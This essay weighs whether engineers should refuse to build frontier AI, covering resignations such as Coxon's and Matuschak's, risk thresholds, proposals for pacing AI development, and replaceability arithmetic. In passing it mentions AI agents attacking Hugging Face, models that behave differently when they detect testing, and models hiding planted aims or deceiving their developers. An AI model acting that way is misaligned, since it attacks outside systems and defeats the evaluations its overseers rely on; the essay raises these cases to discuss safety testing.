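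Some of his remarks seem to conflict. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", but told *WIRED* that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and was not currently cutting corners on safety (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. These remarks are consistent if he considers racing itself irresponsible, however carefully a company does it. He expects the pressure of the race to lead to skipped steps later. He thinks no company can responsibly build AI that outperforms people across a range of tasks unless governments intervene or the whole industry slows down.

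Some evidence suggests that competition already affects safety commitments. The Straits Times reports in *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) that in February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety charter a pledge to halt development if it failed to control its models' risks. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in August for only two weeks, and on 28 August the company began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. The pause shows that a competing company can stop briefly when something has gone badly wrong, but it is weak evidence that one would stop for a year.

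Forlini complains that Coxon's posts were vague. He named no project to shut down and no leader who should resign, and he shared no emails or screenshots. She also writes that he proposed no new legislation, which is a little unfair because he did raise the possibility of a temporary ban, though without details. Her criticism would be damaging if Coxon had accused Anthropic of breaking rules. Someone who refuses to build AI needs less evidence, because the reasons for refusing can already be public, as most of Coxon's were.

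Leaving Anthropic cost Coxon money. Employees there have to stay for six months before they own their first shares, and he left after four. (The four-month figure comes from Axios, which interviewed him about the equity. TechSpot dates his move from OpenAI to July 2026, which would make it about two months.) Axios doesn't say how much he gave up, but with Anthropic about to sell shares to the public, it could have been a large sum. Other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked for years and presumably kept their stock. Coxon kept his equity in OpenAI, so he still profits if that company does well, and would probably lose money if governments took his advice about it.

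The sacrifice is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said, though not that he was right. It also weakens the suspicion that his warning was an advertisement for Anthropic. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* points out that he now has more career choices than before he resigned, so he may have gained in other ways. But he couldn't have counted on his posts reaching more than 100 million people overnight.

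Coxon refuses to help build frontier models, but he is open to working on the problems they cause. He has talked about writing independent commentary on where AI is heading, or perhaps working for an auditing agency or another outside body that regulates AI companies or makes them more open. Such a body might employ people to test frontier models, and its work would probably count as safety work. He remains enthusiastic about what AI could do for biology and medicine. He told *TIME* that he "definitely" regrets his earlier work, and added that the world looked very different three years ago.

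Most of the colleagues Coxon consulted before leaving agreed that the industry's course carried significant risks. He says they stayed because of a kind of fatalism, having accepted that the race would happen and thinking the best they could do was make their own part of it as safe as possible. Many of them would presumably call this a reasoned judgement.

### Andy Matuschak

Andy Matuschak, an interface designer who funds his research through many small contributions from the public, wrote in 2023 that he wouldn't feel comfortable working directly on AI capabilities. He gave up little by refusing, since he wasn't an AI researcher and was never going to do that work. He found it harder to decide about work he badly wanted to do. He had a growing number of ideas for programs built on large language models, including new ways of reading, and wondered whether building even these would add to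 a pace of development he considered reckless.

In his notes on the question, *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?* (2023), he describes himself as an accelerationist about most things, including gene editing and nanotechnology. He wanted to see artificial general intelligence in his lifetime, but "done more slowly" or more carefully. He expected these models to be everywhere soon, so refusing to touch them as a designer might mean "more or less giving up my career".

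When Matuschak raised the problem of speeding up AI with people in San Francisco, one of them told him he wasn't that important, since AI was moving so fast that nobody would notice any acceleration he caused. Matuschak thinks this is basically right about his direct effect. But young designers look up to him, and some might turn to AI because of his example. Start-ups also copy his work. He normally welcomes this, because he relies on others to turn his research into products, but they wouldn't adopt his scruples. Successful copies would attract investors, who in his view do almost nothing except speed things up. So he decided not to show an AI project in public unless it offered a large benefit.

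This argument depends on his being well known, because a designer nobody imitates could accept every step of it and still build the reading program with a clear conscience.

Next he asked what would happen if every inventor followed the same rule, that inventing AI-based interfaces is fine as long as the purpose is low-risk, like reading, and the benefit looks high. He thought AI would then probably displace jobs at an unprecedented rate over the next decade. A sensible rule would forbid only tools that displace people much faster than retraining, new service jobs and welfare systems can absorb them, but nobody can predict whether a particular invention will do that.

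He settled on a cautious version for himself and would not work on any AI application likely to cause meaningful direct job losses until safety nets looked much stronger or something else eased his fears. That ruled out work on self-driving cars, and he admitted he disliked this consequence because so many people die in car accidents. He still wanted self-driving cars eventually, but first he wanted a plan for the 2–3% of American workers they might quickly displace, such as a tax on the productivity gains to pay for pensions and retraining.

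The example shows how much a refusal can harm other people. If self-driving cars would save thousands of lives a year, delaying them by a year means thousands of additional deaths. Matuschak's refusal alone would barely affect either their arrival or unemployment. But if he considers what would happen to jobs if everyone refused, he also has to consider the deaths. He doesn't ignore them, and accepts delayed benefits in exchange for a better route to the same technology.

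Much of the essay concerns motives. Matuschak subscribes to no single moral system and borrows from several. He takes the idea of attending to particular people from Christianity, so he began collecting stories from workers whom AI had harmed or helped, and decided to give extra weight to the least fortunate. He also borrows the Buddhist practice of noticing cravings, which in his case are to win approval and to keep up. The danger of combining traditions is that a person can always find one that permits what they already wanted to do. Matuschak admits to a "nagging hint of motivated reasoning" even after his deliberation.

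He ended by committing not to publish or deploy an AI-based system unless he thought it likely to bring significant social benefit. He would not work on a system that was likely to displace jobs directly, that people could turn directly into a weapon, or that could cause disastrous accidents. He would not uncritically promote other people's AI systems on social networks, and would present his own without hype. He would keep a public list of stories about AI's effects on individuals. He would try giving the public some say in whether he released his first AI project, possibly including the power to make him withdraw it. He would stop working on AI if the work seemed to be corrupting him morally.

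Under these commitments he could still build the reading program, "with numerous caveats". He had considered avoiding AI entirely, but noticed that the idea appealed to him mainly because he felt afraid and overwhelmed. He was willing to make that choice deliberately, but not to escape a hard question. He also thought his creative impulses deserved some weight, and the program seemed harmless. Avoiding AI entirely would have prevented very little harm, and he, and possibly his readers, would have lost a good deal.

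He also didn't feel obliged to switch to safety research, though many people with similar worries do. He is wary of moral theories that create strong duties to act, and he hadn't found a safety project that suited his abilities, though he began spending more time looking. He made these commitments tentatively in the spring of 2023, when GPT-4 was new, and expected his views to "evolve rapidly".

Matuschak and Coxon both thought AI was developing faster than people's ability to control it and wanted it to slow down. But Coxon objects to a race between a few companies, which gives him a reason to leave those companies but little reason to avoid a reading program. Matuschak was also worried about unemployment, so he also had reason to turn down some products that do nothing to make superintelligence more likely.

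### Hinton, Leike and Sharma

News reports often group resignations from AI companies together, but many of the people who resigned did not refuse AI work.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, aged 75, so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Prakash reported in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (2023) that Hinton said Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology, and that he regretted his life's work but consoled himself that somebody else would have done it. He thought companies shouldn't scale AI up further until they knew whether they could control it. That could be a reason to refuse to build it, but it wasn't the reason he gave for leaving, and he continued to support AI's development.

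Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's project for aligning superintelligence, quit the company but kept working on AI. He left in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to new products, and joined Anthropic the same month to continue working on alignment.

It is unclear whether Mrinank Sharma counts as a refuser. He led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until February 2026, when he left with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". He didn't specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, but wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions". Gizmodo quotes him attributing the peril to a series of connected crises as well as to AI and biological weapons. The letter is evidence of moral unease, but it doesn't show that he considered AI work wrong.

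Some people leave for mixed reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose work at OpenAI included forecasting AI's future, told a US Senate subcommittee that he had resigned partly because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly and partly to speak more freely (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). The first reason could justify refusing to work for OpenAI or any company like it. He now leads a small non-profit that studies where AI is heading, the kind of work Coxon says he would like to do.

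### Which roles contribute?

Most people whose work involves AI do something between training frontier models and designing a reading program. A useful definition is that work contributes to advanced AI if it makes the strongest AI systems more capable, or brings them sooner, and a substantial share of the work goes to that end. Counting anything that AI development needs would be less useful, because it would include nearly everyone, even the farmers who grow the engineers' food. Farmers don't meet the narrower definition, because AI engineers eat a tiny fraction of what they grow.

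The table applies three of Coxon's and Matuschak's reasons for refusing to different roles.

| Role | Speeds up the strongest models | Harm from the product itself | Encourages others to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researcher | Directly | Depends on what the model does | If the methods spread |
| Designer of AI chips | Strongly, for every buyer | Very little | Little |
| Data-centre engineer | Depends on who uses the building | Mostly local | Little |
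| Application developer | Slightly, through sales | Depends on the application | Strongly, if well known |
| Open-source maintainer | Strongly for training software, otherwise little | Large for powerful models | Often |
| Ordinary user | Barely | Depends on the use | Barely |

Someone who designs chips for training AI has nearly as strong a reason to refuse as Coxon had. If a new chip does 30% more computing per dollar, every company with a fixed chip budget can buy 30% more computing, including the least careful one, whereas a pretraining researcher's discovery may stay inside one company for months. The reason is weaker because researchers studying how to make AI safe use the same chips, and hospitals and weather forecasters may too. A chip designer could also help slow the race, for example by designing hardware that lets inspectors check how much training a company has done, which would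 make the agreements Coxon hopes for easier to enforce.

How much a data-centre engineer contributes to frontier AI depends almost entirely on the customer. Installing the cooling in a building where a frontier company trains its models contributes in much the same way as designing the chips. In a general-purpose data centre where, say, 5% of the computing goes to frontier training, 95% of the engineer's effort serves other things. Some people object to data centres because they strain local resources and may raise electricity bills, concerns that The Philadelphia Inquirer mentions in *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). An engineer who turned down AI data centres for that reason would be refusing on moral grounds, but the same objection would apply to data centres that do no AI work.

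An application developer adds to the race mainly by paying for a model and attracting customers to it. One developer's effect is usually small, so what the application does is a stronger reason to refuse. Matuschak's commitments would exclude a customer-service program that replaces call-centre staff, but he wasn't very worried about software he might make for three friends. Some developers are closer to capabilities work than they may think, because a program that lets a model plan and act by itself for days makes AI more powerful even if its author has never trained a model.

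Open-source maintainers look after software that anyone may use and change. If the software is used to train large models, they may be helping several frontier companies at once, without pay. But they can withhold only their future work, since the companies can keep using the existing code. Publishing a powerful model for anyone to download is riskier. Matuschak thought that open models might prevent a few companies from controlling AI but would also make misuse easier, and in his notes he suspected that making them freely available to everyone would make things worse. Someone who mainly fears a small group seizing power could reasonably favor publishing.

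The definition mostly excludes ordinary users, because they supply money rather than work, so cancelling a subscription is a boycott. Users contribute a little when they rate a model's answers, if the company trains on the ratings. Contractors who rate answers for pay contribute much more, whatever their job title, since rating answers is part of training the model. Someone could therefore turn down that job and consistently keep using a chatbot to check their spelling, because Coxon's argument gives them a reason to stop helping to build superintelligence but very little reason to stop using a spelling checker.

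## How low the risk would have to be before refusal ends

Most engineers who refuse to build advanced AI would accept the work under some circumstances. Some of their conditions are political, concerning laws, public consent or agreements between companies. Andy Matuschak wanted stronger safety nets before he would help automate jobs, and Jacob Coxon wants government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown first. Geoffrey Hinton's condition concerns knowledge, because companies would first have to learn whether they can control AI. Someone could also refuse until the chance of catastrophe falls below a chosen number.

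One condition for ending a refusal can be met without the others. If every government adopted binding rules tomorrow, researchers would still not know how to align superintelligence. A company could find a reliable way to align it while most of the public objected to its use. So an engineer with more than one condition has to decide whether meeting one is enough.

### Reactor limits and the Compton figure

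Nuclear regulators already use numerical limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of operation. Its benchmark for an accident that releases a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate is 1 in 100,000.

Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. If the annual risk is constant, 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, roughly a hundred times the benchmark for core damage at a nuclear reactor. Human extinction would also be far worse than core damage. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, and nobody died in the accident.

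| Limit or estimate | Chance | Expected deaths if the event killed 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's 10% over a decade | About 1% a year | 86 million a year |
| Reactor core damage | 1 in 10,000 a year | 820,000 a year |
| Large early release from a reactor | 1 in 100,000 a year | 82,000 a year |
| Compton's reported limit | 3 in a million, once | About 25,000 |

Applying the reactor benchmark to human extinction would be very lenient. Suppose each core-damage accident killed 10,000 people, far more than one would normally expect. The benchmark would then allow one expected death per reactor per year. To match that, a technology that could kill everyone would need an annual extinction risk below 1 in 8.2 billion.

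The three-in-a-million figure comes from the US atomic bomb project, where some physicists worried that an explosion might ignite the air or the sea. The magazine Nautilus traces the figure to a 1959 article in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl Buck. In her account, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, decided that work should continue only if the calculated chance of vaporising the world was below three in a million. The scientists' estimate allegedly met that limit.

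So the number was a limit for going ahead, and the evidence for it is another writer's report from fourteen years after the test. Compton's own 1956 memoir describes a different condition, one about knowledge. He recalled agreeing with Robert Oppenheimer in 1942 that the bombs must never be made unless the calculations showed firmly that they could not ignite the air or the sea. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, later maintained that ignition was impossible, which would make any probability irrelevant.

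### Scientific consensus and public consent

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the Statement on Superintelligence, the best-known attempt to set conditions for AI. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it and there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

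A consensus on safety is some way off, since more than a third of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. The statement doesn't specify how many scientists would have to agree, or which ones. Requiring everyone to agree would give Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99%, a veto. Asking only the people who build the strongest models would leave out those who quit because they thought the work too dangerous.

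The words "will be done" require that a working method actually be used, not just that one exist. OpenAI, for example, already had a monitoring system that could have caught the attack on Hugging Face, but hadn't switched it on for those tests. So even if there were a consensus that superintelligence can be built safely, there could still be good reasons to think that a particular company won't do so.

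An engineer could replace the vague standard of consensus with a test. For example, one team could train hidden aims into some models, and a second team could try to find those aims without being told which models had them. Success on many models, including ones much stronger than the tools used to inspect them, would be good evidence of progress. But it wouldn't prove that the method would work on a superintelligence, which might hide its aims in ways the first team hadn't thought of.

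The condition about public consent is harder to interpret. A commenter on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) cited a poll in which 64% of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI until its developers had met a safety condition. But a poll about a principle can't show whether people would accept a particular system with a particular remaining risk. An engineer who wants public consent should say what would count, such as a referendum, a law passed by an elected parliament, or several years of steady support in polls. Someone could reasonably ask why a technology that scientists agree is safe should need more approval than a parliament normally gives.

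The statement also covers only superintelligence, so a person could sign it and go on improving today's models. Doing both is consistent only if those improvements don't bring superintelligence much closer, which is hard to argue if the person works on pretraining at a frontier company.

### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers to keep building, with conditions at each stage. He argued for a slowdown in September 2026, and on 30 November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which describes how a law might impose one. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and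 how quickly capabilities advance across the industry.

The government could also block a model's release, its internal use or the training of a new one if the risk to the public was unacceptable, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. This part is closest to a refuser's condition because it could stop the work altogether. Whether it would do so depends largely on what "unacceptable" means. Two regulators could apply the same law and make opposite decisions about the same model if one allowed a 1% chance of catastrophe and the other allowed 1 in 10,000.

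For the speed limit, Amodei suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will start with 14 days. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Amodei considers six weeks substantial when American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

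The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is nowhere near enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumes that six more generations of models would take AI beyond Anthropic's power to stop it. Six waits of 14 days would then gain 84 days, while six of the proposed legal waits would gain between 360 and 540 days. Amodei wrote in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that an extra "year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The legal waits might just provide that, but the voluntary ones would fall far short. Both totals are probably too high, because people and older models could continue to improve capabilities during each wait.

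A waiting period also ends on a fixed date, whether or not anyone has learned anything. For someone who refuses because nobody knows how to control advanced AI, 90 days without an answer is no reason to return to work. A proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is closer to what that person wants. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he suggested that companies adopt common limits on their models' capabilities and cross each one only after reaching a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

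The proposal needs a measure of capability, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Lower loss usually means a more capable model, but it doesn't capture anything the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. Zvi Mowshowitz points out on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, that OpenAI's own figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit based only on loss would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time. Companies also prepare their text differently, so their loss figures are hard to compare. Pachocki proposes combining loss with other measurements, which any workable limit would have to do.

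### Can anyone measure the risk?

A sceptic could object that a numerical condition is pointless because nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe. Reactor engineers can estimate the risk of an accident from how often pumps and valves fail, but even their calculations need checking against experience. In about 20,000 reactor-years of operation, accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed or badly damaged five power-reactor cores. That is about 1 in 4,000 a year per reactor, or two and a half times the American benchmark. There is no comparable record for checking estimates of the risk from superintelligence.

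Testing can put an upper limit on some risks. If a system fails with probability p each time, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when n ≈ 3/p, so 30,000 trials without a failure would give about 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 1 in 10,000. A limit of three in a million would need about a million trials. AI companies could run that many, but the results would apply only to situations like the ones tested, and a model that detects it is being tested may behave differently in use.

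Very low estimates also depend on the calculation being right. Suppose the bomb physicists had found no chance of igniting the atmosphere, but there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that their work contained a serious mistake, and a 1 in 100 chance of ignition if it did. The overall risk would have been at least 1 in 100,000, more than three times Compton's reported limit. Bomb designers did make a mistake of this kind when they overlooked a reaction in one ingredient of an American hydrogen bomb, which exploded in 1954 with about two and a half times the expected force.

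The objection is therefore right about precise numbers. If an engineer promises to return when the risk falls below three in a million, nobody could confirm that it had. But the same difficulty undermines any claim that the risk is already acceptable. A rough number can still help decide how demanding the tests should be, because someone who would tolerate a 1% risk needs much less evidence than someone who would tolerate only 1 in 10,000.

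Even good evidence may be unavailable to an engineer who needs it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative to keep rivals from using it. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. An engineer outside the company would have to trust METR's judgement, and METR was very uncertain.

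### Does a strict condition mean never?

Amodei writes that people can't reduce the risk to zero but can make it "very small" with the right choices. If so, anyone who demands certainty will refuse forever, and in practice so will anyone whose limit is 1 in 8.2 billion. An engineer with such a limit should admit to opposing the technology permanently. That position is respectable, but other people should know that no safety research could change it.

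In Asia Times, a scientist who signed the Statement on Superintelligence calls it a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause that campaigners asked for in 2023. But the statement sets conditions for lifting the ban, and scientists have reached broad agreement on difficult safety questions before. It would amount to a permanent ban only if "broad consensus" required everyone to agree.

A refuser who wants proof that AI is safe will probably never start building it, and people who continue building can set conditions for stopping that are just as hard to meet. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Nobody is likely to prove that, so a company that waits for proof will probably never stop. Anthropic's pledge to halt, which it dropped in February 2026, was a more specific condition.

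Mowshowitz objects to Amodei's optimism for a related reason. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can bring the risk down to an acceptable level. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But the engineers who refuse want to know first whether safeguards will work for systems that could outwit their makers.

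### What the benefits would justify

How much risk is acceptable also depends on what people would gain. Patients accept operations with a 1% risk of death if their disease is likely to kill them, but they wouldn't accept that risk for a haircut. Amodei hopes AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he has good reason to take the harm of delay seriously.

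That loss can be roughly compared with the risk. Suppose advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year, and developers could make it safer by delaying it one year. During the delay, 10 million people would die whom AI would have saved. To save as many in expectation, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by 10 million divided by the world's population of 8.2 billion, or about 0.12 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should accept the delay if it removes an eightieth of that risk. For someone who puts it at 0.1%, the delay wouldn't be worthwhile even if it removed the risk completely.

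This calculation counts only people alive today. Including future generations would justify much longer delays. But a delay would also leave people exposed for longer to pandemics or wars that AI might have helped to prevent. Developers could still build other kinds of AI without building superintelligence. If specialised systems for biology can produce most of the medical benefits, far fewer people would die because superintelligence was delayed, and a refuser can support those systems in the meantime, as Coxon does.

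Amodei's other worry is that authoritarian governments will build advanced AI first. That might justify accepting a higher risk if careful developers would otherwise lose to careless ones. But it is a reason to prefer one developer over another, and it doesn't make the technology safer. An engineer who accepts the argument should say how much extra risk it justifies, because otherwise a rival's existence could excuse any risk.

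### Writing the condition down

An engineer who set an honest condition for ending their refusal would state in advance what work it covers, what evidence would satisfy it and who would judge that evidence. They would also state whether they require laws as well as a technical method, and how much the expected benefits count. They would set a date to review the condition, since a test that looks demanding in 2026 may be easy to pass, or irrelevant, two years later.

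A pretraining researcher who had resigned could commit to returning only after two independent teams, free to publish their findings, had detected at least 95% of the hidden aims planted in a large set of frontier models. The researcher could also require a law that stopped training at every American frontier company if a later model failed the same test. The 95% threshold is a judgement about how much risk to accept, and others could dispute it, but they could check whether the teams had reached it.

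The condition should also say what would make the engineer more reluctant, such as a model that passed the test and then deceived its developers. The best time to write the condition is before the next job offer, because a large salary makes weak evidence of safety look stronger.

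## Whether one person's refusal makes a difference

A company can hire someone else while an engineer refuses to work until the risk of catastrophe falls. Geoffrey Hinton consoled himself that others would have done his work if he hadn't, and somebody in San Francisco told Andy Matuschak that nobody would notice any acceleration he caused. If they are right, an engineer who refuses to build advanced AI avoids taking part in any harm but doesn't make anybody safer.

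### The replaceability argument

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if one person declined it. The effect of taking a job is the difference between what happens if a person takes it and what happens if they don't. When someone refuses a job, the employer will usually hire somebody else, and if that person would do nearly the same work, the refusal changes almost nothing.

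William MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives the example of Sophie, a doctor who could save ten lives a week working for a charity. If she turned the job down, the charity might hire a slightly less efficient doctor who saves nine, so taking the job saves one life a week rather than ten. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harmful work. If Sophie turns down a job as a petrochemical engineer, somebody else takes it and the company probably emits as much carbon dioxide, or possibly more, since Sophie cares about the climate and her replacement may not.

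The replaceability argument works only if the employer fills the job with someone nearly as good. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours once used replaceability as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs, but backed away from this in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). Employers often find it hard to hire, so a skilled job may stay empty, and the best candidate may be much better than the next. Replaceability makes a person's real effect smaller than it looks, but the argument doesn't establish how much smaller, and even half of a great harm would still be a great harm.

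People also apply the argument to whole companies. According to Euronews' *A gamble with our lives* (2026), Jacob Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff believe that if they slowed down, less careful developers would take their place.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab has 2,000 equally productive researchers and one of them refuses to continue. The lab has a 90% chance of finding a replacement, who would be 90% as productive. These figures are invented, as are the effects of delay below. The lab expects to lose 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 of a researcher, which is 0.0095% of its staff. If progress is proportional to staff, the lab falls behind by 0.0095% of a year, or about 50 minutes, for every year the refusal lasts. The lab would lose about as much working time if every researcher worked 11 minutes less each year.

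Suppose that delaying superintelligence by a year would cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, because researchers would have more time to learn how to control it. With 8.2 billion people alive, that delay would save 82 million expected lives. The 50-minute delay from the engineer's refusal would save about 7,800.

Delay can also cause deaths. About 60 million people die every year. If superintelligence brought medicine that halved that number, a one-year delay would cause 30 million deaths, and the engineer's 50-minute delay would cause about 2,850. On balance, the refusal saves about 4,900 expected lives a year.

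| Change to the example | Delay | Saved by lower risk | Lost to later medicine | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 minutes | 7,800 | 2,850 | +4,900 |
| A year's delay cuts the risk by only 0.1 points | 50 minutes | 780 | 2,850 | −2,100 |
| The refuser is a scarce specialist | 16 hours | 154,000 | 56,000 | +98,000 |
| AI does 80% of the research | 10 minutes | 1,600 | 570 | +1,000 |
| The lab has a 40% chance of finishing first | 20 minutes | 3,100 | 1,100 | +2,000 |

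The size of the lab and the quality of the replacement affect how much good or harm the refusal does. Whether it does good or harm depends only on whether a year's delay removes more than 0.37 percentage points of risk (30 million divided by 8.2 billion). Nobody knows whether it would. Two engineers could agree about everything else in the example and reach opposite conclusions because one expects a year of safety research to achieve ten times as much as the other.

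Fifty minutes is a tiny effect, but anyone who dismisses the refusal because of that should also dismiss the engineer's contribution to curing diseases, which is tiny for the same reason. Each year of refusal lowers the chance of extinction by about one in a million. Gregory Lewis thinks worries about Pascal's mugger should begin below roughly that level, and a ten-year refusal would be clearly above it.

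### Specialists, automated research and rivals

The objections from 80,000 Hours apply most strongly to people with rare skills. The specialist in the table does as much as five ordinary researchers. The lab has only a 50% chance of finding a replacement, who would be half as good, so its expected loss is the work of 3.75 ordinary researchers. Few people have carried out the largest training runs, so such cases probably exist, though a company that relied this heavily on one person would have good reason to train a second.

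The effect of a refusal also depends on where the replacement comes from. If the lab hires a capabilities researcher from a rival, the industry still has one fewer. If it hires a physicist from a bank, the industry has lost almost nothing. If it hires someone who was doing safety work, the refusal has indirectly moved a person from safety to capabilities, and may have made things worse.

AI could make individual engineers matter less. If AI systems did 80% of a lab's research, losing one person would delay the lab by about 10 minutes instead of 50. If computing hardware rather than staff limited the lab's experiments, the loss might cause no delay. But if human checking is the bottleneck, one reviewer's absence can hold up the work of many AI agents, and the delay could exceed 50 minutes.

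When labs compete, one lab's delay postpones superintelligence only if that lab would have built it first, so a 40% chance of finishing first reduces the expected delay from 50 minutes to 20. The refusal also makes a rival slightly more likely to finish first. Frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so suppose that falling a month behind would raise a rival's chance of winning by ten percentage points, and that the rival is less careful, making its superintelligence five points more likely to kill everyone. The 50-minute delay would then cause about 47,000 expected deaths, six times the number of lives that the lower risk saves in the original example.

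If the engineer had worked for the less careful company, the same refusal would have saved 47,000. A modest difference in safety between companies can therefore matter more than the delay. This is a problem for Coxon, who left Anthropic despite considering it far more responsible than OpenAI. Anyone who stays for this reason also has a problem, because they have to be right that their employer is the careful one, and people at rival companies probably believe the same about theirs.

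### Delayed benefits

The worked example assumes that AI medicine would halve deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers a much larger benefit. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He calculates that they could expect about 1,400 if superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately, with a risk x of killing everyone, would then increase life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

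A high average lifespan doesn't make a 97% risk acceptable. At that level everybody almost certainly dies, and the average is high only because of a 3% chance of extremely long lives. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and his later models give less weight to each extra year of an already long life.

He then asks how long to wait if waiting makes AI safer. His basic model assumes that everyone has the same chance of dying each year until superintelligence arrives, about one in 40. If launching today carries a 10% risk, then the 2.5% of people who die during a year's wait would each have had a 90% chance of surviving the launch. The wait is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about 2.2 percentage points. The one-point reduction in the worked example is too small, so by that standard the engineer's refusal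 does more harm than good.

But if one person in 40 died in the coming year, there would be about 205 million deaths, whereas 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. The simplification exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay, because most people alive today are decades from death. With 62 million deaths, a year's wait has to lower the risk by only about 0.6 percentage points, so the refusal does good again.

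The refusal also looks better if AI medicine adds fewer years to the lives it saves. If it gave each person it saved ten more years, and extinction took 40 years from the average person, the refusal in the worked example would save about 312,000 years of life and lose 28,500.

In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best delay is no more than a few years. Launching early is favoured if safety research progresses very fast, because waiting soon becomes unnecessary, or very slowly, because waiting is nearly useless. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after a sufficiently advanced system exists, when researchers can study it directly, so he often favours building the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it fully.

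If Bostrom is right, a pretraining researcher who resigns now delays the wrong stage, and would do better to help build the system and then refuse to help release it too early. That advice assumes that a system is fairly safe while it stays in the laboratory, but most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI was still testing. It also assumes that a company in a close race will pause when its finished product is most valuable.

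All these calculations count only people who are alive now. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he would not defend this approach as the correct moral view overall, only as one worth examining. In the paper, he cites his 2003 work, which showed that even very long delays can be best if future generations count and delay lowers existential risk.

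In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's 2026 paper accelerationist and says he finds accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The label fits Bostrom's preference for reaching advanced AI quickly, but not his preference for pausing before release. Bostrom also denies that his models imply any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, work could move to less scrupulous developers, or people could pause too early, decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered.

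### Refusal as a signal

An engineer who leaves quietly affects AI only by no longer contributing work. One who explains the decision in public also gives outsiders evidence of what people inside the companies believe, and that evidence is stronger if the decision required a sacrifice, as Coxon's did.

In the worked example, withholding a year of work saves about 4,900 lives on balance. A law that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point without delaying medicine would save 82 million lives in expectation. A public refusal that raised the chance of such a law by one in 17,000 would do as much good as withholding the work. Nobody can measure a change that small, but a public refusal by someone with a large audience could easily matter more than the work they withhold.

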